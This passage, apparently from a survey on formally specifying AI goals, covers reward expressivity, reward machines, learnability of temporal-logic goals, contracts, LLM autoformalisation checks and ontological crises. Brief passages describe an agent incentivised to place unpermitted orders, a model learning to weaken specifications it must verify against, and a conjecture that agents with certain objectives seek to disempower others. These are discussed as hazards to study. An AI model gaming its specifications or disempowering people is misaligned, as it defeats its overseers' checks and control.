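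Abel and colleagues prove the opposite case, in which the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns it into the version above. Such goals are not rare. The researchers drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the policies in a set became less alike. They also give an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists in a known finite environment, and constructs one if it does.

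They also prove that even if a goal can be expressed by a reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in both. A reward that expressed the goal for one version of a system may therefore need replacing when a successor moves to a new environment, even though the goal has not changed.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. The reward hypothesis, due to Richard Sutton, holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, or between lotteries over histories, and show that the hypothesis holds if and only if the preference meets five conditions:

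1. **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the preference ranks one above the other or treats them as equally good.
2. **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
4. **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
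5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step *t* in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and they guarantee a utility function *u* over histories. The fifth turns it into a reward. Write *t·h* for the history that starts with step *t* and continues with *h*. The condition is then

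u(t·h) − u(t·h′) = γ(t)[u(h) − u(h′)].

Let h′ be the empty history, with utility 0, and write r(t) for u(t). This gives u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which is the familiar sum of discounted rewards.

The fifth condition also explains the two-state example. The agent should repeat its first move, so in the second state left must be worth more than right if it went left first, and less if it went right first. A factor that is never negative can shrink a preference but cannot reverse it. A utility function over histories can express this goal by giving left-left and right-right a score of 1 and the others 0. However, the reward for a step then becomes u(h·t) − u(h), which may depend on everything that has happened so far, and a limited agent may be unable to store that history or compute the reward.

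Hard limits on averages cause a different problem. Suppose the household wants to spend as little as possible, provided that average waste stays at or below half a litre a week. Plan A costs 10 and wastes half a litre, while plan B costs 5 and wastes a full litre, so A is better because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin flip decides between each of these plans and plan C, which costs 10 and wastes nothing. Both mixtures meet the limit, and the one with B is cheaper, so the preference reverses and violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and conclude that some goals of this kind can't be represented by any utility function over histories.

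Using several rewards at once is one way round these limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, there is some set of rewards that picks it out. However, Bowling and colleagues point out that using several rewards means giving up at least one of the axioms.

### Reward machines add memory

A reward machine is a small finite-state automaton that runs alongside the environment. At each step it takes the currently true labels as input, moves to its next state and outputs a reward. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of delivering coffee to an office. The machine changes state when the agent picks up the coffee, and outputs a reward when the agent then reaches the office. The same visit without the coffee gives no reward, so the reward is not Markov in the environment's states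 alone. Ordinary learning algorithms still work because the reward is Markov in pairs of an environment state and a machine state.

A machine with one state can express any Markov reward. Three states are enough to express the goal of doing the same thing twice: a start state, one that records "left" and one that records "right". A small machine can also express the permission and response rules.

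| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Permitted request, no order yet | Waiting | 0 |
| Idle | Permitted request, and an order in the same step | Idle | +1 |
| Waiting | Order with permission | Idle | +1 |
| Idle or waiting | Order without permission | Rejected, and the run ends | −10 |
| Idle or waiting | Anything else | No change | 0 |

The numbers introduce preferences that the formulas did not contain. Earning 1 for each answered request gives the agent a reason to encourage requests. If the designer instead subtracts 1 for each step spent waiting, the agent has a reason to prevent them. Under this penalty, if permission has lapsed and the agent expects to wait more than ten steps, an unpermitted order at −10 loses fewer points than waiting. A designer can find such problems much more easily by reading the table than by reading ordinary code in which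 the reward is hidden.

Because its memory is finite, a reward machine cannot count without limit. It can check that the agent has answered up to five outstanding requests, but not that the number of orders matches the number of requests however many pile up. Recent work extends the machines in several directions:

- Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, add a stack, so that a machine can reward an agent for finding treasure in a maze and retracing its steps to the exit. The stack can make the policy enormous. With four directions and up to 20 stored moves, there are more than a trillion possible stacks. In the maze, however, the agent only needs to see the top entry, which leaves five cases.
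- Counting reward automata, from 2024, use counters. With two or more, they can express anything a computer program can recognise, but the policy again grows with the values the counters can reach.
- Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, build the machine from a language designed for monitoring software, which handles counting and conditions with parameters. A parameter could tie each order to its own request.
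- *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) deals with noisy rewards, which an ordinary machine cannot represent because each transition pays a fixed amount.

The basic finite version is still in use. *RM-VLM* (2026) builds reward machines from task descriptions in ordinary language. It defines them in nearly the same way, but adds optional accepting and rejecting states that end the run.

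### Most temporal goals come without a learning guarantee

An agent that does not know how its environment works must learn to satisfy a formula. Yang and colleagues judge such learning by the "probably approximately correct" standard. For any tolerance ε and failure rate δ, the agent must find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of trials it needs must grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

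They prove that an LTL formula meets this standard across all environments if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps always settles whether it holds. "Act now and at the next step" is finitary, but "eventually reach the goal", the permission rule and the response rule are not.

The proof rests on a pair of environments that look alike. In one, action 1 leads to the goal with probability *p* on each try and action 2 leads to a trap with probability *p*; otherwise nothing happens. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent that knew which environment it was in could keep choosing the right action and reach the goal with certainty. After *N* tries in which nothing happened, it can only guess, and in at least one of the environments it will guess wrong at least half the time. The chance of *N* uneventful tries is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the failure rate can stay below δ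 only if

½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, which means N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For a failure rate of 10%, the agent needs about 1,600 tries if *p* is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if it is one in a million. The agent does not know *p*, so no number of tries is certain to be enough. Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms and found that the number of samples the algorithms needed rose steeply as *p* fell.

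The theorem limits what an agent can learn about an unknown environment, but some rules don't require the agent to learn about it. A designer who controls the ordering routine can enforce the permission rule by making the routine check for permission before every order. The response rule is harder to enforce because it may depend on things outside the agent, such as whether the shop's website is working.

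Turning the formula into a discounted reward does not avoid the problem. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, explain that if the reward for reaching a goal is 1, discounting reduces it to γᵏ when the agent arrives at step *k*. Suppose one route reaches the goal in a single step with probability 0.6, and another takes ten steps but always succeeds. With γ = 0.9, the risky route is worth 0.54 and the safe one 0.35, so the agent chooses the risky one. Setting γ to 0.99 fixes this case, but not one where the safe route takes 100 steps. Without discounting, the reward matches the goal exactly, but the usual learning guarantees no longer apply.

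Published translations have also contained mistakes. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) reports that in 2019 other researchers found counterexamples to a 2014 method for turning LTL formulas into automata that issue rewards. The methods that replaced it are correct only as certain settings approach a limit that no actual run reaches. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still describes the choice of reward as a crucial obstacle and proposes a more flexible scheme of rewards and discounts.

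Other researchers have settled for weaker guarantees. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) presents an algorithm whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero, although it may still occasionally produce bad policies. Palasamudram and colleagues improve on this for goals of reaching a target, to which other LTL goals can be reduced. At stage *k*, their algorithm assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, and it is set to keep both its error and its failure rate to at most 1/2ᵏ. Eventually the assumption becomes true, and the permitted error becomes smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. The failure rates add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on every policy the algorithm produces is optimal.

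The agent cannot tell when it has reached that stage, because this depends on the same unknown probabilities. A validation gate has to accept or reject a successor at a particular time, and a guarantee that the policies will eventually be right does not show whether the current policy is right.

### Contracts for the code itself

A program contract states what must be true when a piece of code starts (the precondition) and when it finishes (the postcondition). The grocery agent's ordering routine might have the precondition that the household has approved the order and the postcondition that the log contains exactly one new entry, within budget. A verifier can try to prove that the routine meets its contract on every input and that the rest of the program never calls it without that approval.

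A contract suits self-modification well because the agent can rewrite the routine repeatedly and the gate can require a new proof against the same contract each time. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets a contract, so a gate that requires proof will sometimes reject a good change. The contract also covers only the program's data. It can guarantee that an entry appears in the log, but not that there is milk in the fridge. It constrains a language model only through the code that carries out the model's choices.

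For contracts, the equivalent of the agent that never acts is a routine that runs forever. Under the weaker of the two usual definitions of correctness, such a routine meets any postcondition, because it never reaches the point where the postcondition must hold. The stronger definition also requires the routine to finish.

A designer can use several of these languages in one system. A contract can enforce permissions, a temporal formula can require the agent to answer requests by a deadline, and a utility function can rank the choices that remain.

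### Goals that resist ranking

Utility functions and rewards both assume completeness, the first of Bowling and colleagues' conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that accepting the reward hypothesis therefore rules out goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that this makes utility functions unsuitable for systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives.

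The argument relies on results in population ethics, many of them due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One of the simplest compares four populations:

- **P:** a million people with a very high welfare of 100.
- **Q:** the same million at 101, plus a very large number of people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living.
- **R:** as many people as in Q, all at 2.
- **S:** as many people as in Q, all at 3.

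Q is at least as good as P, since everyone in P gains and the extra lives are worth living. R is at least as good as Q if the added group is large enough, because R is equal and most people are better off. S is better than R, because everyone has more. Yet many people believe that a population with excellent lives, such as P, is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, such as S. A utility function gives each population a number, so it must violate at least one of these four judgements, because satisfying them all would require P's number to be greater than itself.

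Eckersley argues that learning the utility function from people does not solve the problem, because the result is still a ranking. Some philosophers accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build a disputed answer into a powerful system. He prefers to make the objective uncertain, either by leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked or by giving a probability that one outcome is better than the other.

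Both methods require a minimum amount of uncertainty. If only one comparison in the circle were unranked, the others would settle it by transitivity, so at least two must be unranked. With probabilities, every possible ranking violates at least one step of the circle, so the chances of violating each step must add up to at least 1. In a circle of n + 1 steps, at least one step therefore has a chance of being violated of at least 1/(n + 1), which is 25% in the example above.

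The argument is convincing for systems that have to compare whole populations, but weak against a utility function for groceries. Replacing numbers with logic does not avoid it, because an agent that maximises the probability of satisfying a formula still ranks every policy. An agent that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could ask a person, choose at random or look for a better option, and he admits that none of these is ideal. Leaving two outcomes unranked also does not stop a self-modifying agent from creating a successor that ranks them, so the specification would have to forbid this explicitly.

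Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will nearly always try to disempower others, while those with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives.

### Whether anyone can specify harm completely

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes a broader claim, that no specification can ever capture harm completely. Let O be the true classification of a situation as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain the classification is before anyone consults the specification, and the mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that

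I(O; I) < H(O)

whenever harm is external to the specification.

By definition, however, I(O; I) = H(O) − H(O | I), where H(O | I) is the uncertainty that remains after consulting the specification. If the specification determines which situations are harmful, no uncertainty remains, so I(O; I) = H(O). In a world with four equally likely situations, two of them harmful, H(O) is 1 bit, and a specification that lists the two harmful situations supplies exactly 1 bit.

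Externality is the assumption that rules out this case. In the proof, Young takes it to mean that O contains information not present in I, which is equivalent to H(O | I) being greater than zero, so the theorem assumes its conclusion. In the ordinary sense, being external does not imply that any information is missing, since a photocopy is external to the original and can still contain every word. Young's discussion of how to test the result uses "less than or equal to", which is true of any specification.

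A counting argument gives a weaker result. If there are infinitely many possible situations, there are more ways to classify them than there are finite texts, so some classifications have no complete specification. This does not show that harm is one of those classifications. If there are finitely many situations, a complete list exists in principle, though it could be far too long to write.

Young's examples are more convincing than the theorem, and they are good reasons to expect any practical definition of harm to have gaps. Chemotherapy is harmful in one context and beneficial in another, and people may recognise a harm, such as a biased algorithm, only years after it began. The permission rule doesn't need a definition of harm because the household judges each order itself, but it protects the household only from harms its members can recognise when they approve an order.

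## Translating a goal into formal language and checking the translation

A household that wants its grocery agent to follow a formal specification will probably not write the specification itself. A language model can translate an ordinary sentence into one, and a verifier can then prove that the agent's code meets it. But the verifier cannot detect a mistranslation, because it checks the code only against the specification and has no access to the original sentence.

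*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a request to sort a list. The formal version requires the output to be in increasing order, and a verifier proves that the program meets this requirement. But a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list also meets it, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

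### Too loose and too strict

Each behaviour can be modelled as a pair (x, y) of an input and an output. Let I be the set of behaviours the author intends and S the set the specification permits. The specification is faithful if S = I. It is too loose if S contains a behaviour that is not in I, too strict if I contains a behaviour that is not in S, and it can be both at once.

Successful verification shows that P ⊆ S. If S ⊆ I also holds, then P ⊆ I and the program does what its author intended, but the verifier does not check that S ⊆ I. In the sorting example, S contains the pair ([3, 1, 2], []) and I does not, so a program that returns an empty list for [3, 1, 2] can pass. When a specification is too strict, correct programs fail to verify and somebody investigates, but when it is too loose, incorrect programs can pass without giving anyone a reason to investigate.

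(The word "sound" is a trap in this literature. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, use it for a specification that is not too loose, while Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses it for one that is not too strict.)

An extra precondition can make a contract looser. One faulty contract in Amster and colleagues' collection, for a routine that swaps two integers, adds the precondition that the first integer is zero. If the first integer is anything else, the contract permits any output.

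Experts also miss these faults. Lahiri describes a contract that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, for finding the common elements of two lists. The contract requires every item in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result satisfies it. It should have required an item to be in the result *if and only if* the item appears in both lists.

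One easy check is to look for a trivial program that meets the specification, such as one that returns nothing. Similarly, an agent that never orders milk trivially satisfies the rule "act only with permission". According to Amster and colleagues, an earlier system called AlphaVerus automates this search because a model rewarded for verified code will otherwise learn to weaken the specification. A self-modifying system allowed to adopt any change it can verify would have a similar incentive if it also wrote the specifications.

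### How much to formalise

Lahiri uses "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does, and "intent formalization" for the translation of informal intent into checkable specifications. He argues that users can choose how much to formalise depending on how reliable the result has to be, and reports early results for each level of formalisation.

| Specification | How a machine checks it | Reported result |
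|---|---|---|
| Tests that clarify the request | It runs the program on a few examples | With a tool called TiCoder, developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time, up from 40% |
| Conditions inside ordinary code | It evaluates them whenever the program runs | Conditions written by models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects |
| Full specifications in a language such as Dafny | It proves that the program meets them on every input | A system called VeriStruct verified nearly all the functions in 11 data-structure modules |
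| A domain-specific language | A compiler generates correct code from the specification | A system called 3DGen produced verified parsers for 20 network formats |

TiCoder has a model write several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user about those inputs. For example, if the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder may ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, it discards every candidate that keeps duplicates. The household wouldn't need to read a formula to answer a similar question about whether 30 ml left in a carton counts as waste. But if all the candidates are based on the same misreading of the request, their outputs won't differ on that point, so TiCoder won't ask about it.

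The evidence is limited. The TiCoder study had 15 participants and used benchmark problems. 3DGen worked from published standards that describe the formats in detail, and few goals have such descriptions. Lahiri's main concern is that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", so every automatic check relies on a substitute for the user's judgement.

### How often models write faithful specifications

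Programming contests offer one way to test translations, because their organisers have already decided which answers are right. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write specifications for 581 contest problems, then ran the specifications on test cases, including some that competitors had designed to break one another's programs. A specification had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid or incorrect ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, and other leading models on 51 to 58%. The models often failed on problems they could solve with a correct program. When a model judged the specifications instead, it missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

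*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. It required a model to prove that each specification accepts the correct outputs, and the best specification writer passed on only 28% of 164 short tasks. However, when the same model tried to prove this for specifications written by human experts, it succeeded on only 30%. The low pass rate therefore reflects the limits of the prover more than the quality of the specifications.

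Translation becomes riskier if the model can see the code that the specification is meant to test. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a requirement and a program that violates it, without mentioning the fault. Only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs got a specification that the researchers' automated tests classed as faithful. Across all three models, 185 of the 2,709 attempts produced a specification that the faulty program passed. In 111 of these, the model described the bug as intended behaviour, and in the other 74 the specification was too loose to expose the bug.

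This suggests that whoever writes the specification should not see the code, but hiding it makes proofs harder. On correct programs, the verifier could prove 23% of the specifications when the models saw only the code, 18% when they saw both the requirement and the code, and 9% when they saw the requirement and the function's signature. A specification that copies the code is easy to prove because it restates what the code does, which also makes it poor evidence that the code meets the requirement.

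### Translating the specification back into English

The tool that Amster and colleagues built, also called claimcheck, checks a specification against the original request. The obvious way to do this is to show a model both texts and ask whether they agree. The trouble is that a model that has just read "sort a list" expects the formal text to describe sorting, and may read it that way. Claimcheck therefore splits the job in two:

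1. One model receives the formal text, without the request, and describes in plain English what it guarantees.
2. A second model receives the request and this description, without the formal text. It decides whether they express the same guarantee, and names any difference.

In one example, the request is to remove the front element of an array. The contract requires the result to equal a[0..a.Length − 1], which looks plausible. The first model describes this as all the elements except the last one, so the second model only has to detect the mismatch between "front" and "last".

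The researchers tested the tool on 3,234 pairs, each with a requirement and a formal text. Some of the texts are Dafny contracts, and the rest are mathematical statements in the proof languages Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. They created faulty pairs by altering one side of correct pairs. All 182 faulty Dafny pairs still pass verification. They also rewrote 1,029 formal texts without changing the meaning, for example by merging two conditions with "and", so that a judge could not score well just by detecting edits.

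The score is macro recall, which is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs the judge accepts and the percentage of faulty pairs it rejects. A judge that accepts every pair scores 50.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call that sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same call with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
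| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Claimcheck's judge also receives the list, so the middle row shows how much of the improvement comes from the list alone. That share is about two-fifths on Lean, Isabelle and Rocq and just over half on Dafny, and the two-step design accounts for the rest. There is good evidence for the explanation about expectations. When the researchers let the first model see the request, the share of faulty pairs that claimcheck caught fell by 6 to 9 points.

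Claimcheck improves on the call with the list mostly by raising fewer false alarms. On Lean, it caught fewer of the faulty pairs, 88.4% against 95.9%. Someone deciding whether to trust a specification might prefer extra false alarms to missed faults, because a false alarm only requires a second look.

The two-step method's advantage also disappears with a strong enough judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91.4 to 94.8 in a single call, and its two-step score was within a point of its single-call score with the list. Weaker judges gained much more, up to 27.5 points over the plain single call. This comparison used a less accurate variant in which the judge also sees the formal text, so the standard version may keep a small lead. An earlier comparison cited in the paper, on Lean statements written by models, favoured the single call. Better models may therefore not need back-translation.

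A related method replaces the second model with a solver. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, formalise a rule, translate the result into English, and formalise that English again. The solver then searches for a case in which one formula is true and the other false. If it proves there is none, the formulas are equivalent. They tested this on 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules. As measured by a separate language model, meaning changed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much in the rules that failed the check as in those that passed.

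A specification can pass this check and still be wrong, as Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge. The faulty sorting specification would probably pass, since "the output is in increasing order" translates into English and back unchanged. The missing condition was lost in the first translation, and the solver never compares anything with the original request.

### When the most common answer is wrong

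Another option is to have a model formalise the goal many times, group the equivalent results, and choose one from the largest group. This voting works if the wrong formalisations differ from each other more than the correct ones do. It fails if the model keeps making the same mistake (correlated error).

Dai and colleagues show this with task 135 of HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. The task is to find the last drop in a list, meaning the last position where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is no drop. Positions are counted from 0, so in the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] the only drop is at position 1 and the correct answer is 1.

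Let r be the answer, D(r) mean that there is a drop at r, and L(r) mean that there is no drop after r. The specification that the model wrote most often, in 8 of 30 samples, was

r = −1 ∨ (D(r) ∧ L(r)).

The correct one appeared in only 5 samples. It is equivalent to

(r = −1 ∨ D(r)) ∧ L(r).

The two formulas differ only in their brackets. In the first, r = −1 makes the whole formula true, so the answer −1 is always acceptable. In the second, L(−1) must also hold, which means the list has no drop. A buggy program that stops searching just before position 1 returns −1 for the list above. This answer satisfies the first formula but not the second.

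The wrong formula wins the vote, eight to five. The researchers estimate that the model writes this formula 27% of the time and the correct one 17%, so more samples would make the wrong one more likely to win.

Their solution is to have the model formalise the goal in two languages built so that a mistake in one is less likely to recur in the other. They call the languages contrapuntal, after the musical technique of combining independent melodies. The method has four steps:

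1. The model writes ten valid draft specifications in ordinary logic.
2. An algorithm cuts the drafts into fragments and turns the fragments into the building blocks of two new languages. Both languages can express every draft, but a draft never has the same structure in both. For "if p then q", one language might have the blocks "if p then …" and "q", while the other has "if … then …", "p" and "q".
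3. The model writes ten specifications in each language, directly from the task description.
4. A solver compares the two sets. The method accepts a specification only if the solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

In task 135, the correct drafts gave each language a building block that allows −1 only under a condition. The specifications that matched across the languages were correct.

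Dai and colleagues tested the method on HumanEval+, which adds more tests to HumanEval, and on harder contest problems from LiveCodeBench. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted all the reference answers and rejected every buggy program they tried. Compared with the best alternative in each setting, the method raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by an average of 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench.

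These gains are relative. In absolute terms, 44 to 69% of the accepted specifications were correct by this standard, depending on the model and benchmark. Some of the rest may be faithful, because a solver timeout counts against a specification, but this is still too unreliable for a gate that acts without human review.

The method also returns no specification for most tasks. It accepted one for 30% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 73% and 49% for voting. The low acceptance rate seems justified, because the first drafts included a correct specification for only 39% and 13% of the tasks, and a system about to act on a goal is usually better off with no specification than with a wrong one.

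Changing the specification language reduces correlated error but does not remove it. On HumanEval+, when two specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time if they were in the same language and 21.9% of the time if they were in different languages. On LiveCodeBench, the rates were 10.1% and 5.7%. The specifications in both languages come from the same drafts, so if none of the drafts is right, a mistake can pass into both.

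### A disagreement that only the user can settle

In Task 154 of HumanEval, a program must check whether a second word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside a first word. A rotation moves letters from the front of the word to the back. The description doesn't specify what to do if the second word is empty. One could answer yes, because an empty string is part of every string, or no, because there is no word to find.

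When the model wrote specifications in ordinary logic, 22 of the 30 were valid. Thirteen of them required "yes" for an empty second word, while a group of two required "no". Voting would have chosen "yes" and hidden the disagreement. In the contrapuntal languages, eight of the ten specifications in one language required "no", and all ten in the other required "yes". The results in either language alone suggested a confident answer, so the gap in the description became visible only when the two were compared.

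The benchmark's reference answer is "yes", but its author chose that answer and nothing in the wording requires it. No solver or additional sample can determine which answer a particular user wants. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) lets judges answer "not decidable" when reasonable readings of the source text lead to different judgements. The researchers found task 154 while inspecting results by hand, and have not yet tested how often such a conflict signals a real ambiguity. Two languages can also disagree because the model made a mistake in one of them.

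### From short tasks to broad goals

Most of these experiments start with one short requirement, but real documents contain many, and errors accumulate. If a model translated each requirement faithfully 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would translate all the requirements in a list of twenty faithfully only 36% of the time.

Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, found that two copies of GPT-4.1 mini agreed far less often on the eligibility rules of clinical trials when the rules contained more conditions. For each of 96 trials, one copy turned the numerical rules into a formal condition, the other wrote a program from its own reading of the text, and Dafny checked whether the two matched. They matched for 59.3% of the documents overall, 78.6% of those with up to three conditions, and 15.4% of those with eight or more. Part of the disagreement comes from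 the design, since Maji told one copy to read literally and the other to consider clinical intent.

The study also shows that agreement can easily mislead. In an earlier version, both models worked from the same list of extracted facts, and 50 of 52 documents passed at the first attempt because the models had almost nothing to disagree about. In the later version, when a weaker model wrote the programs, one program passed by calling the formal condition it was supposed to match, so the verifier was comparing the condition with itself.

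Before requirements can be translated, someone has to find them. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) gave a language model descriptions of three robot scenarios, from which they had already extracted 71 requirements by hand. The model missed 28 of them, including conditions for detecting failure, and added plausible ones that the descriptions did not contain. Checking the translations of the requirements it did list would not reveal the missing ones. Another 19 of the 71 could not be verified in the researchers' formal model of the robots. When the language model was given verifiable requirements and only had to translate them, 95.8% of its formulas compiled, but a judge model and exact matching together confirmed only 77.8% as correct.

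Newer models will probably improve on most of these numbers, but the experiments' reliance on known answers will be harder to overcome. Those answers were contest results, reference programs, or correct pairs that the researchers then damaged. A broad goal such as "don't waste any" has no known correct translation. The closest substitute is the list of verdicts on twenty or thirty cases that the household wrote down before anyone formalised its instruction. A program can check the formal version against those verdicts, but passing every case shows only that the formal version is right about the situations the household thought to include.

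## Keeping the goal's terms tied to the world when the system's model changes

The household's formal rule requires that stock(*d*) > 0 on every day *d*. Suppose the agent's model represents milk as a list of cartons, and "stock" adds up their volumes. A later version of the agent switches to tracking servings per person because this predicts shopping needs better, and its new model has no cartons. The formula is still syntactically valid, and a program can still evaluate it. But the list of cartons is now empty, so the sum is zero, and the agent orders milk every day even when the fridge is full.

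An ontology, in this field, is the set of things and properties a system uses to describe the world. An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal uses terms that its new ontology does not contain. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms, leaving the definition with nothing to apply to.

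A designer could avoid the crisis by keeping the agent's ontology fixed, but the agent could then never learn that its programmers were wrong about the world. Soares (2015) points out in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that reality looked Newtonian to scientists of past centuries, and that today's physics may also be mistaken or incomplete.

### A goal of making diamonds

*Ontology identification problem*, on the reference site Arbital, considers the seemingly precise goal of making as much diamond as possible, where diamond is defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The imagined agent has unlimited computing power, so any failure must have another cause. The designer may still not know what carbon is ultimately made of, or how the agent's model represents it.

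AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its inputs and gives shorter programs more weight. The program that best predicts AIXI's webcam input may contain a detailed model of the world. But nobody knows what format that model has, and that alone prevents anyone from writing a function that counts the diamonds in it.

Arbital therefore describes a variant, AIXI-atomic, that considers only universes made of classical atoms. Each carbon atom is an object of type 6, and the utility function counts the type-6 objects bonded to four others. This count is well defined in every universe the agent can consider. Then the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. Classical atoms do not behave that way, but a classical universe could contain an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. This becomes the agent's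 best explanation because its designer ruled out all the better ones. The agent now tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside the computer and assigns no value to the diamonds in our world.

The common-sense response is instead to redefine a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports no known formula for it. Rebinding also requires new decisions about what is valuable. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so an agent that has just learned about neutrons must decide whether carbon-14 counts toward its goal. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, which is harder to answer once one knows that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them.

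A real system would probably face this problem long before it discovered new physics. The problem arises as soon as the system finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds, as it did when the grocery agent replaced cartons with servings.

### Translating the goal state by state

De Blanc offers a formula for rebinding, but only for small models with a finite number of hidden states. For each of the agent's actions *x*, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model is O₀, the new one is O₁, and the goal U assigns a number to each state of O₀.

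To carry the goal over, de Blanc looks for a stochastic map φ, which takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The translated goal is U∘φ, so a new state's score is the average score of the old states it maps to. He also needs a map in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. He chooses the two maps together so that each model can simulate the other:

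1. Start in a new state, translate it into the old model, take an action there and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts for that action, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ.
2. The same should hold with the models swapped, so φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ.
3. Translation should preserve the predicted observations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ to A₀.

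The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) measures each mismatch. It is zero when the distributions P and Q are the same, and grows when Q gives a low probability to something that is likely under P. The best maps minimise the total,

Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹),

where D adds up the divergences of a matrix's columns. (The formula printed in the paper puts both maps around each A, which the sizes of the matrices do not allow. The version here follows the paper's text.)

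Before switching the agent on, a programmer could write the goal for one ontology that people understand, then use this method to translate it automatically into a family of others.

### The corridor with an extra square

De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares. It can move left or right, stays where it is if it walks into an end wall, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A hill-climbing program, which makes small changes to the maps as long as they reduce the total mismatch, produced this φ as the best result of ten runs:

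| New square | Old square it maps to | Score for "stand at the right end" | Score for "stand on the third square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Second | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Second (0.503) or third (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | Third | 0 | 1 |
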